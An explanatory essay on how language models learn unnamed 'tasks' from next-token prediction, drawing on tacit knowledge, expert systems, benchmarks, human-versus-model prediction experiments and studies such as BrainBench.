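# Finding the tasks hidden in text that language models have and have not learned

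## What is an unlabeled task, and how does a model learn one from text?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Large language models, which run today's chat assistants, are neural networks with anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train them only to predict text, most of it from the web. After this training, they can add numbers, translate between languages and answer questions about history, although nothing in the text marks where an addition or a translation begins. An unlabeled task is a skill, such as addition or translation, that helps with prediction on some stretches of text but has no label in the data. A model may learn a great many such skills, and people have names for only some of them.

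### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). In their running example, a model receives "So long and thanks for" and predicts the next token, giving "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

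During training, the network produces probabilities like these at each position in a text. An algorithm compares them with the token that came next, then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Later stages of training teach the base model to follow instructions and solve problems with checkable answers.

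Pretraining lowers one number, the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. Suppose a model gives the last three words of "The square root of 4 is 2" probabilities of 1/8 for "4", 1/2 for "is" and 1/4 for "2", and each word is one token. The three terms are 3, 1 and 2 bits, so the loss is their average, 2 bits. People often quote the perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Here it is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on how the text splits into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that split text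 the same way.

Now suppose the model learns to take square roots, and the probability it assigns to "2" rises to nearly 1. The last term drops to about zero, which lowers the loss to 1.33 bits and the perplexity to about 2.5. The "4" stays as hard to predict as before because the writer could have chosen almost any number, so that part of the loss is irreducible.

Nobody had to tell the model that this text teaches square roots. In ordinary supervised learning, people label every example with an answer, such as a star rating for a review. *Language Models* (2023) explains that running text needs no such labels, because the model predicts each word from the words before it and the text already contains the correct answer.

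### A corpus as a pile of exercises

The view that plain text teaches many tasks at once goes back to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-2. The paper starts from supervised learning, where a system estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. A system that does many tasks also has to account for which one is wanted, so it should estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$. The task, input and output can all be written as text. For example, a translation exercise can be a single string with the words "translate to french", then an English text, then a French one.

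Once the exercise is written as a string, its supervised loss is the same sum as before, taken only over the French tokens. A model that predicted every token in the corpus as well as possible would also predict those French tokens as well as possible. So the minimum of the unsupervised loss is also a minimum of the supervised loss.

This argument assumes a perfect predictor, which no real model is. Radford and colleagues acknowledged this. In their preliminary experiments with such formatted exercises, large models learned several tasks, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. For ordinary web pages, the researchers speculated that a large enough model will learn the tasks demonstrated in text "in order to better predict them".

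The researchers tested this speculation by training GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents and then trying it on standard tests with no further training. On CoQA, a set of conversations about documents, it scored 55, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on the test's 127,000 or more examples. The speculation looks right on this evidence, but when the researchers read the answers, GPT-2 often seemed to use crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. It had learned something that lowers the loss, but perhaps not reading comprehension in the usual sense.

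Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, formalized the multitask view. In their model, each training text is generated by drawing a task $\phi$ at random from a fixed set and then sampling tokens from that task's distribution $P_\phi$. The learner sees only the tokens. Assuming, among other things, that tasks are distinguishable and none is arbitrarily rare, they show that enough worked examples in a prompt will identify the right $\phi$. They conclude that prompting identifies a task more than it teaches one. Real text fits this model less neatly, because one sentence can require grammar, geography and arithmetic together, and some tasks may almost never appear.

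### Addition, translation, chess

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "2534 + 7261 =", which is followed by 9795. The model needs no label because whoever wrote the page also wrote the answer. A model could in principle memorize sums, but a rule for adding takes far less space to store than a list of answers for all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

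This sum needs no carrying, so a model that only adds each column separately will get it right. If the second number were 7466, the answer would be 10000, and a carry would run from the last column through all the others. A model that writes its answer from left to right would then have to work out the last column before it could write the first digit. Success on the original sum is therefore evidence only that the model has learned the easier rule of adding each column separately, not that it has learned to carry.

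The GPT-2 paper lists examples of translation from the model's training data. One gives the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", then the words "translated to English", then "Patented without government warranty". To predict the English well, a model has to connect *brevet* with patents and reverse the order of *garantie* and *gouvernement*. The words "translated to English" show that a translation is coming, but the model learns to predict them like any other text.

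Radford and colleagues deliberately removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training data. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the rest, roughly 500 times less than earlier work on translation without paired examples had used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English, while the best system without paired examples at the time scored 33.5. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary.

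Language models learn to translate partly from translations that appear in their training text without being labeled as such. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training data of PaLM, a large Google model, and found over 30 million translation pairs across at least 44 languages, none of them included on purpose. In small-scale experiments, this bilingual text made a substantial difference to translation, though the effect was smaller in larger models. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) also reports that, for models trained without deliberately paired texts, the amount of incidental bilingual text significantly affected how well they translated individual words.

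Predicting chess moves is a task whose answer depends on something the text never states. In one common notation, a move is written as the square a piece leaves followed by the square where it lands. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) gives the prompt "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1". The piece on f1 is a bishop, and it can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A model that predicts g1 has probably failed to track that the piece is a bishop, and one that predicts g2 has probably failed to account for the pawn there. Since the text never mentions bishops or pawns, a good predictor has to keep something like a board and update it with every move, along with whose turn it is and which special moves remain legal.

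In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small network on the characters of 16 million recorded human chess games without giving it the rules. The network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. It could not have done this by recalling old games, because in a sample of 100 games, all differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. Karvonen could also read the contents of a square from the network's internal activity with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for an untrained network.

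### The definition

An unlabeled task is a family of contexts in which the same rule lowers the loss, though nothing in the text marks the family or names the rule. The contexts can look different, as when sums appear in homework, invoices and baseball reports. One family can also contain another, as the family of all sums contains sums without carrying. This definition does not depend on the stronger idea, proposed by Michaud and colleagues, that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible units, each either learned or not.

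A task's effect on the average loss depends on how often its contexts occur and how much the rule lowers the loss when they do. If a rule lowers the loss by 3 bits on one token in a million, learning it perfectly lowers the average loss by 0.000003 bits per token.

Two different rules can do about equally well on familiar text. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained several kinds of network to output the full chess position after every move of a game. These networks were trained with labels, but the lesson also applies to unlabeled learning. On human games, performance had largely levelled off by about 18 million parameters. On games of random legal moves of the same length, the networks still differed clearly at more than twice that size. A network can do well on human games partly by relying on memorized openings and likely arrangements of pieces, which random play removes.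 A low loss on human games therefore shows that a model has found some rule that works there, but not which one.

A task is defined by the text, so predicting where the bishop lands is a task whether or not any model can do it. A capability is a task that a given model can perform when asked or trained in at least one reasonable way. A feature is a part of a model's internal activity that responds to one recognizable property of the input, such as a pawn on c2. Finding a feature does not by itself show that the model uses it.

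### Learned, hidden, missing or impossible

A model may learn a task and show it in its behavior. Karvonen's network, for example, makes legal moves when you play a normal game with it.

A model may have learned a task but not perform it without a hint in the text. Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one. Without that hint, the average score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. The summaries were poor even with the hint (three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0), but the hint clearly changed what the model did.

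When games began with 20 random moves, Karvonen's chess network beat a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish only 16.7% of the time. Its win rate rose to 43.2% when Karvonen added to its internal activity a direction that separates strong players' games from weak players' games, so the network could already play better than it had. Karvonen suggests that it played badly because a network trained to predict will continue a game that looks incompetent with more incompetent moves.

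Other tasks are learnable but not learned. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, wrote 91 small tasks and tested nine models on them at intervals through the first trillion tokens of training. Some tasks chained two or more steps, such as translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards, which gives "olleh". Scores on chains that involved reversal mostly stayed at zero throughout. Each chain has only one correct answer, so a better predictor could find it. However, Liu and colleagues tested the models only by prompting, so a score of zero cannot fully rule out a capability that another method would reveal.

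A model can also lose a task it has learned. In one experiment in *Just Go Parallel*, a model received all its paired translations at the start of training, and its ability to translate had disappeared by later checkpoints.

Finally, some text cannot be predicted at all, such as the winning numbers in a list of fair lottery draws. Strictly speaking, predicting them is not a task, because a model can learn nothing that lowers its loss. But the loss stays high, as it does on a task the model has failed to learn, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from the loss alone.

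In each of these cases, people may or may not have a name for what the model learns. Karvonen's network also learned to estimate the players' skill, well enough to separate weak from strong in about 90% of cases. He could check this because chess has a standard skill rating and the game database listed it. Without that rating, the network might have formed the same estimate, but nobody would have had a ready way to look for it. Nobody can give an example of a task that is still unnamed, because describing it would name it. There is still good reason to expect such tasks, because people follow many rules of language and craft that they cannot put into words. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

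A model's loss doesn't directly show what the model has learned or what it could still learn. As Liu and colleagues point out, loss measures how much a model improves with more computation, but not which skills it gains. Their 91 tests are better for both purposes, but only for tasks that somebody thought to write down. While using a model, a person may stumble on an unnamed task it has learned. If a task is both unlearned and unnamed, there is no behavior to notice and no test for it, and the only sign of it is a loss slightly higher than it had to be.

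## Why can nobody list the hard tasks that text contains?

Nobody has come close to listing everything that good prediction of text requires, so we can't find the tasks a model lacks by testing it on every item. People do much of what text records without being able to explain how. Skills also combine into more tasks than anyone could write down, and people often notice a skill only when they find a person or machine that lacks it.

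### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was riding a bicycle. He had already pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist usually can't explain how she keeps her balance, and may even be wrong about it. We recognize a friend at a glance, but any description we give of their face will probably fit millions of other people. British police in Polanyi's day asked witnesses to assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the result was only one clue among others.

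Polanyi thought this follows from how attention works. When we do something skillfully, we attend to the whole and rely on the parts. If we shift our attention to the parts, we perform worse. For example, if you say "table" twenty times while listening only to the sound, the word stops meaning anything. Because skilled people perform well partly by not watching themselves, their accounts of what they do are unreliable.

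Text is full of the results of such skills. A doctor's notes may list a patient's symptoms and then give a diagnosis. Polanyi observed that medical students can't use their textbook knowledge of each disease's symptoms until they have practiced at the bedside. To predict the diagnosis well, a model needs some equivalent of the doctor's judgment, which the notes don't explain.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a related argument in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), using an example from chess. A strong player teaches a weak one every rule and maxim she can think of. The weak player can recite them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. We could give him another rule about when to use the maxims, but then he would have to know when to use that rule, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't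 consist only of knowing facts.

Philosophers still dispute this conclusion. Small's *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* describes a recent debate between intellectualists, who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and anti-intellectualists, who usually trace their view to Ryle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle denied that an intelligent act needs a separate act of considering truths, which is a narrower claim than many readers have thought. The dispute makes little difference to whether people can list tasks, because even if a skill consists of knowing truths, the skilled person may not be able to recite them.

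In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) applied Polanyi's point to computers. A programmer has to write out each step of a procedure, so a task that people understand only tacitly is hard to program. Autor's examples include breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a brief glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. He called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox and discussed machine learning as a way around it, because a machine that learns from examples may infer a rule that nobody has stated.

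Language models get around Polanyi's paradox in this way, but the paradox applies again when someone checks what a model has learned, because the person writing the test has to think of the rule, or at least of some cases where it matters.

### The order of adjectives

English speakers say "a small old wooden box" and hear "a wooden old small box" as a mistake, but most can't explain why. Textbooks for foreign learners give the usual order as opinion, size, age, shape, color, origin, material and purpose. Native speakers follow this order even if they have never seen it written down.

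The rule is an unlabeled task, and we can estimate how much learning it improves a model's predictions. Suppose a model can already predict that a writer will use "small", "old" and "wooden", but not in which order. Three adjectives have six possible orders. If the model gives all six equal probability, the order alone adds $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, to its loss. Learning the rule reduces this to almost zero.

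The textbook list also only approximates what speakers do. "Big bad wolf" sounds natural even though it puts size before opinion. Scontras, Degen and Goodman (2017), in *Subjectivity Predicts Adjective Ordering Preferences*, found that speakers tend to put the less subjective adjective closer to the noun. People can disagree more easily about whether a box is small than about whether it is wooden, so "wooden" goes next to "box". This account is simpler than a list of eight categories, but it took experiments to establish, even though fluent speakers were already following the pattern.

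### Asking experts for their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried on a large scale to get people to state what they know. They built expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from knowledge supplied by specialists. DENDRAL worked on problems in chemistry, and MYCIN on the diagnosis and treatment of infections. Under a typical MYCIN rule, if a blood sample contained a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism that grows without oxygen, and the organism had probably entered through the gut, then it was probably a *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.9.

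Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, named acquiring experts' knowledge as an important technical problem in building expert systems. *Knowledge Engineering* (1984), a chapter by the builders of DENDRAL and MYCIN, reports that the most difficult part came before anyone wrote a rule, when the engineer had to help the expert work out which concepts the problem involved and how they fit together. The words experts used with newcomers were probably inadequate for solving hard problems. The builders concluded that the knowledge they needed was "impossible to define as one complete block".

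The builders therefore collected the expert's knowledge in a loop. The expert suggested rules, the engineer entered them and reran old cases, and the expert then tried new cases until something went wrong. They often found gaps in the knowledge only at this last stage. For example, the first version of DENDRAL had a function that gave the atomic weights of several common elements, and the builders had to change it whenever a new element or isotope came up.

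The builders had also assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others. Some experts couldn't, mainly because they struggled to put a number on how certain a conclusion was. They needed to see similar rules first to judge whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker. This fits Ryle's argument, since these experts could use evidence well but had trouble stating how much weight they gave it.

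Experts also left out the conditions under which their rules stop working. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that these systems often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. An expert can state a sound rule and never mention its exceptions, because when one comes up the expert just does something else.

This difficulty became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. According to Tom Gruber's *Knowledge Acquisition*, it was the main reason expert systems did not become ubiquitous, although they had many successes in diagnosis, classification and design. So experts could state much of what they knew, given enough time and test cases, but they could not state all of it in advance. *Learning Linear Causal Models* adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview.

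### Skills multiply when they combine

Suppose that people could state every basic skill. They would still have trouble listing the tasks in text, because one passage often calls for several skills at once. A joke about a tax return might require arithmetic, some tax law, irony and a sense of how accountants talk. If there are 1,000 basic skills, the number of ways to choose four of them is

$$\binom{1000}{4} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 41 \text{ billion}$$

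A person who spent one minute on each combination, without stopping, would need about 79,000 years. Adding a fifth skill raises the number of combinations to about 8 trillion.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical account of how a model could become good at so many combinations of skills. In this theory, each short piece of text comes from a random draw of several skills, and understanding the text requires all of them. Each piece comes with fill-in-the-blank questions that test understanding. A model's competence at a skill or a combination of skills is how well it answers the questions on pieces that involve that skill or the whole combination.

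The theory also assumes that the model's errors on these questions fall at the same rate as its reducible loss, the part that a better predictor could remove. Because the skills are mixed at random, a small set of pieces that the model fails on can't contain most of the pieces for many different skills. So a low overall error rate implies a low error rate on nearly every skill. By the same reasoning, if the reducible loss falls to a quarter of its earlier value, the theory guarantees the same competence at combinations of four skills as it did before at single skills. A model could reach this level without having seen most of the combinations in training.

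If this is right, a model doesn't have to be taught each of the 41 billion combinations separately, and perhaps a tester doesn't have to test each one. The tester could try a random sample and estimate the success rate on the rest. But the guarantee covers only nearly all skills and combinations, and it doesn't identify the exceptions. It also assumes that skills are mixed at random, which is unrealistic because writers combine algebra with geometry far more often than algebra with limericks. Some combinations seem harder than their parts. Liu and colleagues, for example, found scores near zero on most chains of steps that included reversing a word. Sampling combinations at random also requires a list of the basic skills, which Arora and Goyal's mathematics assumes exists but doesn't provide.

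### Noticing a skill when it is missing

In the blog post *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) describes reading tens of thousands of samples written by language models, in which some mistakes turned up only about once in 200 samples. nostalgebraist argues that until readers see such a mistake, they don't notice that the model has been getting the thing right, just as we don't give other people credit for remembering that water flows downhill.

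One of the samples, from OpenAI's large 2020 model GPT-3, starts as a nearly word-for-word copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. In the plot summary, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. Then, without any transition, the text becomes a cheerful review that recommends the film. Keeping dead characters dead is a task because it lowers the loss on stories, and staying in the same genre from one paragraph to the next is a task too. Hardly anyone would have thought to list either ability before seeing a model fail at it.

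A surprising success can reveal a skill too. Polanyi cites an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle. The twitch was so slight that they couldn't feel it, and the experimenters could observe it only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. No questionnaire would have uncovered this skill, since the people who had it didn't know they were doing anything.

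We can also start from the text and ask what a perfect predictor would have to do. nost, who no longer endorses everything in the post, gives several examples. A perfect predictor could write a textbook on étale cohomology, an advanced area of modern geometry, because such textbooks exist and predicting them well requires knowing the subject. It could play every part in a round table of the world's leading economists, with each one's style of thought, new arguments and slight personal biases. It could translate between any two languages that a linguist can translate between.

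This approach doesn't depend on what current models get wrong, so it can find tasks that a collection of observed failures would miss. But it produces only tasks that a person can already imagine. Textbooks, round tables and translations are easy to list because they have names. Within the round table there must be many smaller tasks, such as predicting when a particular economist will concede a point, and somebody has to think of each one separately. An approach that starts from what human experts can do will also miss any task that text contains but no writer performs.

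### What tacitness does not prevent

People have nevertheless put into words a great deal about skills that once seemed tacit. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, for example, has more than 1,800 pages, most of them about patterns that native speakers follow without thinking.

Polanyi accepted that studies of people's movements can identify some of the muscular actions behind a skill, and that we might find out how cyclists keep their balance. But he claimed that people could ride before anyone had found this out. He added that such studies are always incomplete, because learning the separate movements doesn't teach you to coordinate them. Ryle was more optimistic. He wrote that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. His example was logic, where people reasoned well long before Aristotle, and logicians later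 extracted the rules from that reasoning.

A researcher who has studied a rule may be able to state it even when the people who follow it cannot. Whether people can put something into words also depends on their language. Trott reports in *Language models and the ineffable* that English speakers agree much better on words for what they see than on words for what they smell, while speakers of Jahai, the language of a hunter-gatherer community, name smells as consistently as sights.

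Trott raises a difficulty specific to models trained only on text. Any test for such a model has to consist of words, so nobody can test it for an ability that can't be expressed in words. Few of the tasks discussed here run into this limit. To test adjective order, you only need to compare the probabilities the model gives to "a small wooden box" and "a wooden small box". The tester has to know which phrase sounds right, but doesn't need to know the rule. A test requires examples with known answers, and people can often supply good examples of things they can't explain.

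Polanyi's argument about anatomy shows the same difference between having a skill and being able to check it. He claimed that even a thousand thin cross-sections of the body would not give a student a surgeon's knowledge of where the organs lie, because the student would still have to put the sections together in their imagination. But if the sections come with their order and spacing, they determine the position of every organ, so an examiner could use them to mark the student's answers even though the student lacks the skill of using them.

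Because the rules are tacit, nobody can list them all by introspection. Finding each one takes an investigation, and somebody first has to suspect that there is something to investigate. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) argued that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. If he was right, no procedure would lead linguists or anyone else through all the tacit rules, and they could never know that they had found them all.

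### Lists by hand, and how long they lasted

Many people together might list more of these tasks than one person could. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) presented the largest attempt of this kind, BIG-bench. More than 440 authors contributed to its 204 tasks, which cover subjects from linguistics and biology to social bias and software development. In one task, the model has to pick the sentence with its adjectives in the right order, so the contributors did manage to include a rule that most speakers can't state.

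The project revealed behavior that close observers of language models had missed. In July 2021, nost wrote that larger models improve gradually at everything, with arithmetic in GPT-3 the only exception nost knew of. That November, nost added a correction because early BIG-bench results included tasks on which models improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. A broad set of tests revealed these sudden improvements, which reading tens of thousands of samples had not.

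However, BIG-bench soon became outdated as a list of what models couldn't do. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) picked out 23 BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. When they prompted models to reason step by step before answering, one model beat the average rater on 17 of the 23. Their paper appeared about four months after the BIG-bench paper.

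Later authors wrote much harder lists. In July 2025, the research organization Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, which had 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best score at the time was about 5%. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

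The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set between them. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 43 problems and was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even specialists who knew which tasks they wanted to test had trouble writing them down correctly.

A model that solves nearly all of these problems can very probably solve many other research-level problems with definite answers. How much we can infer about tasks in general depends on how people chose the problems. If somebody drew 43 tasks at random from a larger collection and a model solved them all, we could be 95% confident that the model would fail on less than 7% of the collection. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of solving all 43.

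Nobody drew the Tier 4 problems or the BIG-bench tasks at random from the tasks in text, because that would have required a complete list of those tasks. Someone could draw passages of text at random, but the passages aren't labeled with the tasks they contain. Tier 4 includes only problems that are hard for people and have answers a computer can check. That rules out a round table of economists, which has no such answer. It also rules out keeping a dead character dead, which is easy for people, although GPT-3 failed at it.

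Once a hard task is on a public list, developers can measure progress on it and train models to do it better. They can't target a task that nobody has named, although models may still learn it as they get better at prediction in general. Models will therefore probably learn the named tasks first, and the tasks they still can't do will increasingly be unnamed.

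## Does text contain tasks that no human performs?

Some text is harder to predict than it was to write. A chemist who writes down a melting point has just measured it, but a model has to infer it from the rest of the page. So even a complete list of the tasks people perform when they write would leave out some that good prediction requires. Trained systems have already learned a few tasks that people do badly, or that nobody knew could be done from the data.

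### Why prediction can be harder than writing

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He wrote that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts, in reply to people who thought that a model trained to imitate human text could never learn abilities that humans lack.

One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes. A writer can pick 53 and 59, multiply them and write "3127, 53, 59". To predict the "53", a model has to factor 3127, which is easy because the number is small. If the primes have several hundred digits each, the writer's computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to factor the product in a reasonable time.

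Another example uses hash functions, which turn any input into a string of fixed length and are quick to compute but very hard to reverse. Suppose a page lists hashes, each followed by its input, and every input is eight random lowercase letters. There are $26^8$ possible inputs, or about 209 billion. A model that can't reverse the hash can do no better than spread its probability evenly over them, so each input adds

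$$\log_2 26^8 \approx 37.6 \text{ bits}$$

to its total surprise. A model that could reverse the hash would reduce this to almost nothing. If the page gave each input before its hash, the model would only need to compute the hash, as the writer did.

A model predicting ordinary text also often has to infer things that the writer already knew. Scientists have seen their data before they write a results section, and journalists know what happened before they report it. People make mistakes without trying to, but a model predicting those mistakes has to work out which ones a particular writer is likely to make. Karvonen's chess network similarly learned to estimate players' skill from their moves, which the players didn't need to do in order to play.

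In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concluded that predicting text is "harder than being an actual human". Commenters objected that people have open-ended prediction tasks too, such as predicting exactly what they will see next, which is, in the limit, as hard as predicting the internet. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant to compare perfect performance at the two tasks. He meant that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, which the objection doesn't refute.

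### Tasks that a model may never learn

Reversing hashes would lower a model's loss, but that doesn't mean any model will learn to do it. One commenter on the same post saw no reason to think that existing kinds of network could ever predict that well, especially with a realistic size and amount of training text. Another replied that Yudkowsky never claimed they would become perfect predictors, only that imitating people doesn't limit them to human ability.

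The first commenter is probably right about hashes. A network does a limited amount of computation before it predicts each token, while reversing a hash by trial and error can take billions of attempts. Training also works through small adjustments that each have to improve prediction a little, and a network that has learned half of a method for reversing a hash probably predicts no better than one that has learned none of it. By contrast, a model that knows slightly more biology can predict experimental results slightly better, so training can improve its predictions gradually.

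Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't establish which tasks beyond human ability a model will learn. Finding out requires comparing people with trained models.

### People and models predicting the same text

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models on ordinary web text. An earlier presentation had given a perplexity of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the human figure, which came from extending a curve far beyond the small models used to fit it.

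In their first experiment, 60 people read the start of passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and guessed the next token. After each guess, they saw the correct token and guessed the one after it. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, beat every player.

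Practice didn't clearly help. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a similar result from Goldstein and colleagues, who found that 50 people together predicted 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

The game may have been unfair to people, who don't normally think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing awkward fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names, whose frequency models estimate far better than people do. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the models' advantage, because the GPT-Neo models did about equally well on passages from their training data and on passages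 held out from it.

Scoring only top guesses also ignores the rest of a model's probabilities. A person can't write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a page, so the second experiment estimated human perplexity indirectly. In each round, a player saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token. One was the true token, and the other came from GPT-2 small. The player estimated the probability that the first candidate was correct, choosing from 11 options (1% to 99%).

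Such answers give the ratio $r(x, y \mid c)$ of the probabilities a person assigns to an alternative $x$ and the true token $y$ after the context $c$. With enough ratios, you can recover the person's probability for the true token:

$$h(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x, y \mid c)}$$

For example, suppose only three tokens are possible and a player thinks each wrong one is half as likely as the true one. The ratios are 1 (for the true token itself), 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so the player's probability for the true token is 1/2. For a real vocabulary, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from the few alternatives that GPT-2 small generated, and weighted the answers because the model generated some tokens more often than others.

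By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has only 117 million parameters. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment because the 1,640 comparisons covered just 120 passages, the calculation assumes that all players shared the same probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. People are also bad at giving well-calibrated probabilities, which can raise their measured perplexity even if they understand the text well. However, the method also has a known error that favors people, since it underestimates a predictor's loss when there are few comparisons per passage.

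The guessing game is enough to show that people predict web text worse than even small models did in 2022, and newer models predict it better still. Yet people wrote more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from every clue, including those that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

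### Why readers miss what models miss

Suppose you try to find GPT-3's missing skills by predicting each token on a page yourself and marking the ones that you get right and GPT-3 gets wrong. GPT-3 misses 44% of tokens. You would probably get fewer than 29% of those right, since most of the tokens you can predict are easy ones that GPT-3 also predicts. On the rest, you both fail, and you can't tell whether the next word was unpredictable or whether you and the model lack the same skill.

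Reading what a model writes works better, and nostalgebraist found the Dumbledore who died and came back this way. But readers only catch failures that look wrong to them. If a model imitating a novelist uses "which" slightly too often, a program that counts words might detect it, but most readers wouldn't. Readers can therefore find skills that people have and a model lacks, but they will miss most of the skills that both lack.

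### Predicting the results of experiments

BrainBench tests one of Yudkowsky's examples, the results section of a scientific paper. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version of each that kept the background and methods but substantially changed the result. The test was to pick the original abstract from each pair.

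Luo and colleagues measured each language model's perplexity on both versions and counted the less surprising one as its choice, without asking it any questions. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Human accuracy rose only to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on an item.

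Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had done this by remembering the published abstracts and found no sign of it. The same check flagged the Gettysburg Address, which models have surely seen many times. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, which were less likely to have appeared online before training.

The edited versions might also have sounded slightly unnatural. If that alone explained the models' advantage, they should have done nearly as well when they saw only the sentences with the altered results. They did much worse, so they were using the background and methods too. Some of their advantage may still have come from wording rather than neuroscience.

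How hard an item was for a model was only weakly related to how hard it was for people, with an average correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did well on BrainBench. Models can therefore learn whatever patterns they use without reading text in the order that people do.

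Neuroscientists predict results when they plan experiments, so humans already perform this task. But the people who wrote the training text were reporting results rather than predicting them. Luo and colleagues suspected that models might have learned to predict results anyway, and had to build a test to find out.

### Working out who wrote a page

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how much models can infer from text about details that most writers don't set out to reveal, such as where they live and how old they are. In one comment from the paper, the writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this maneuver.

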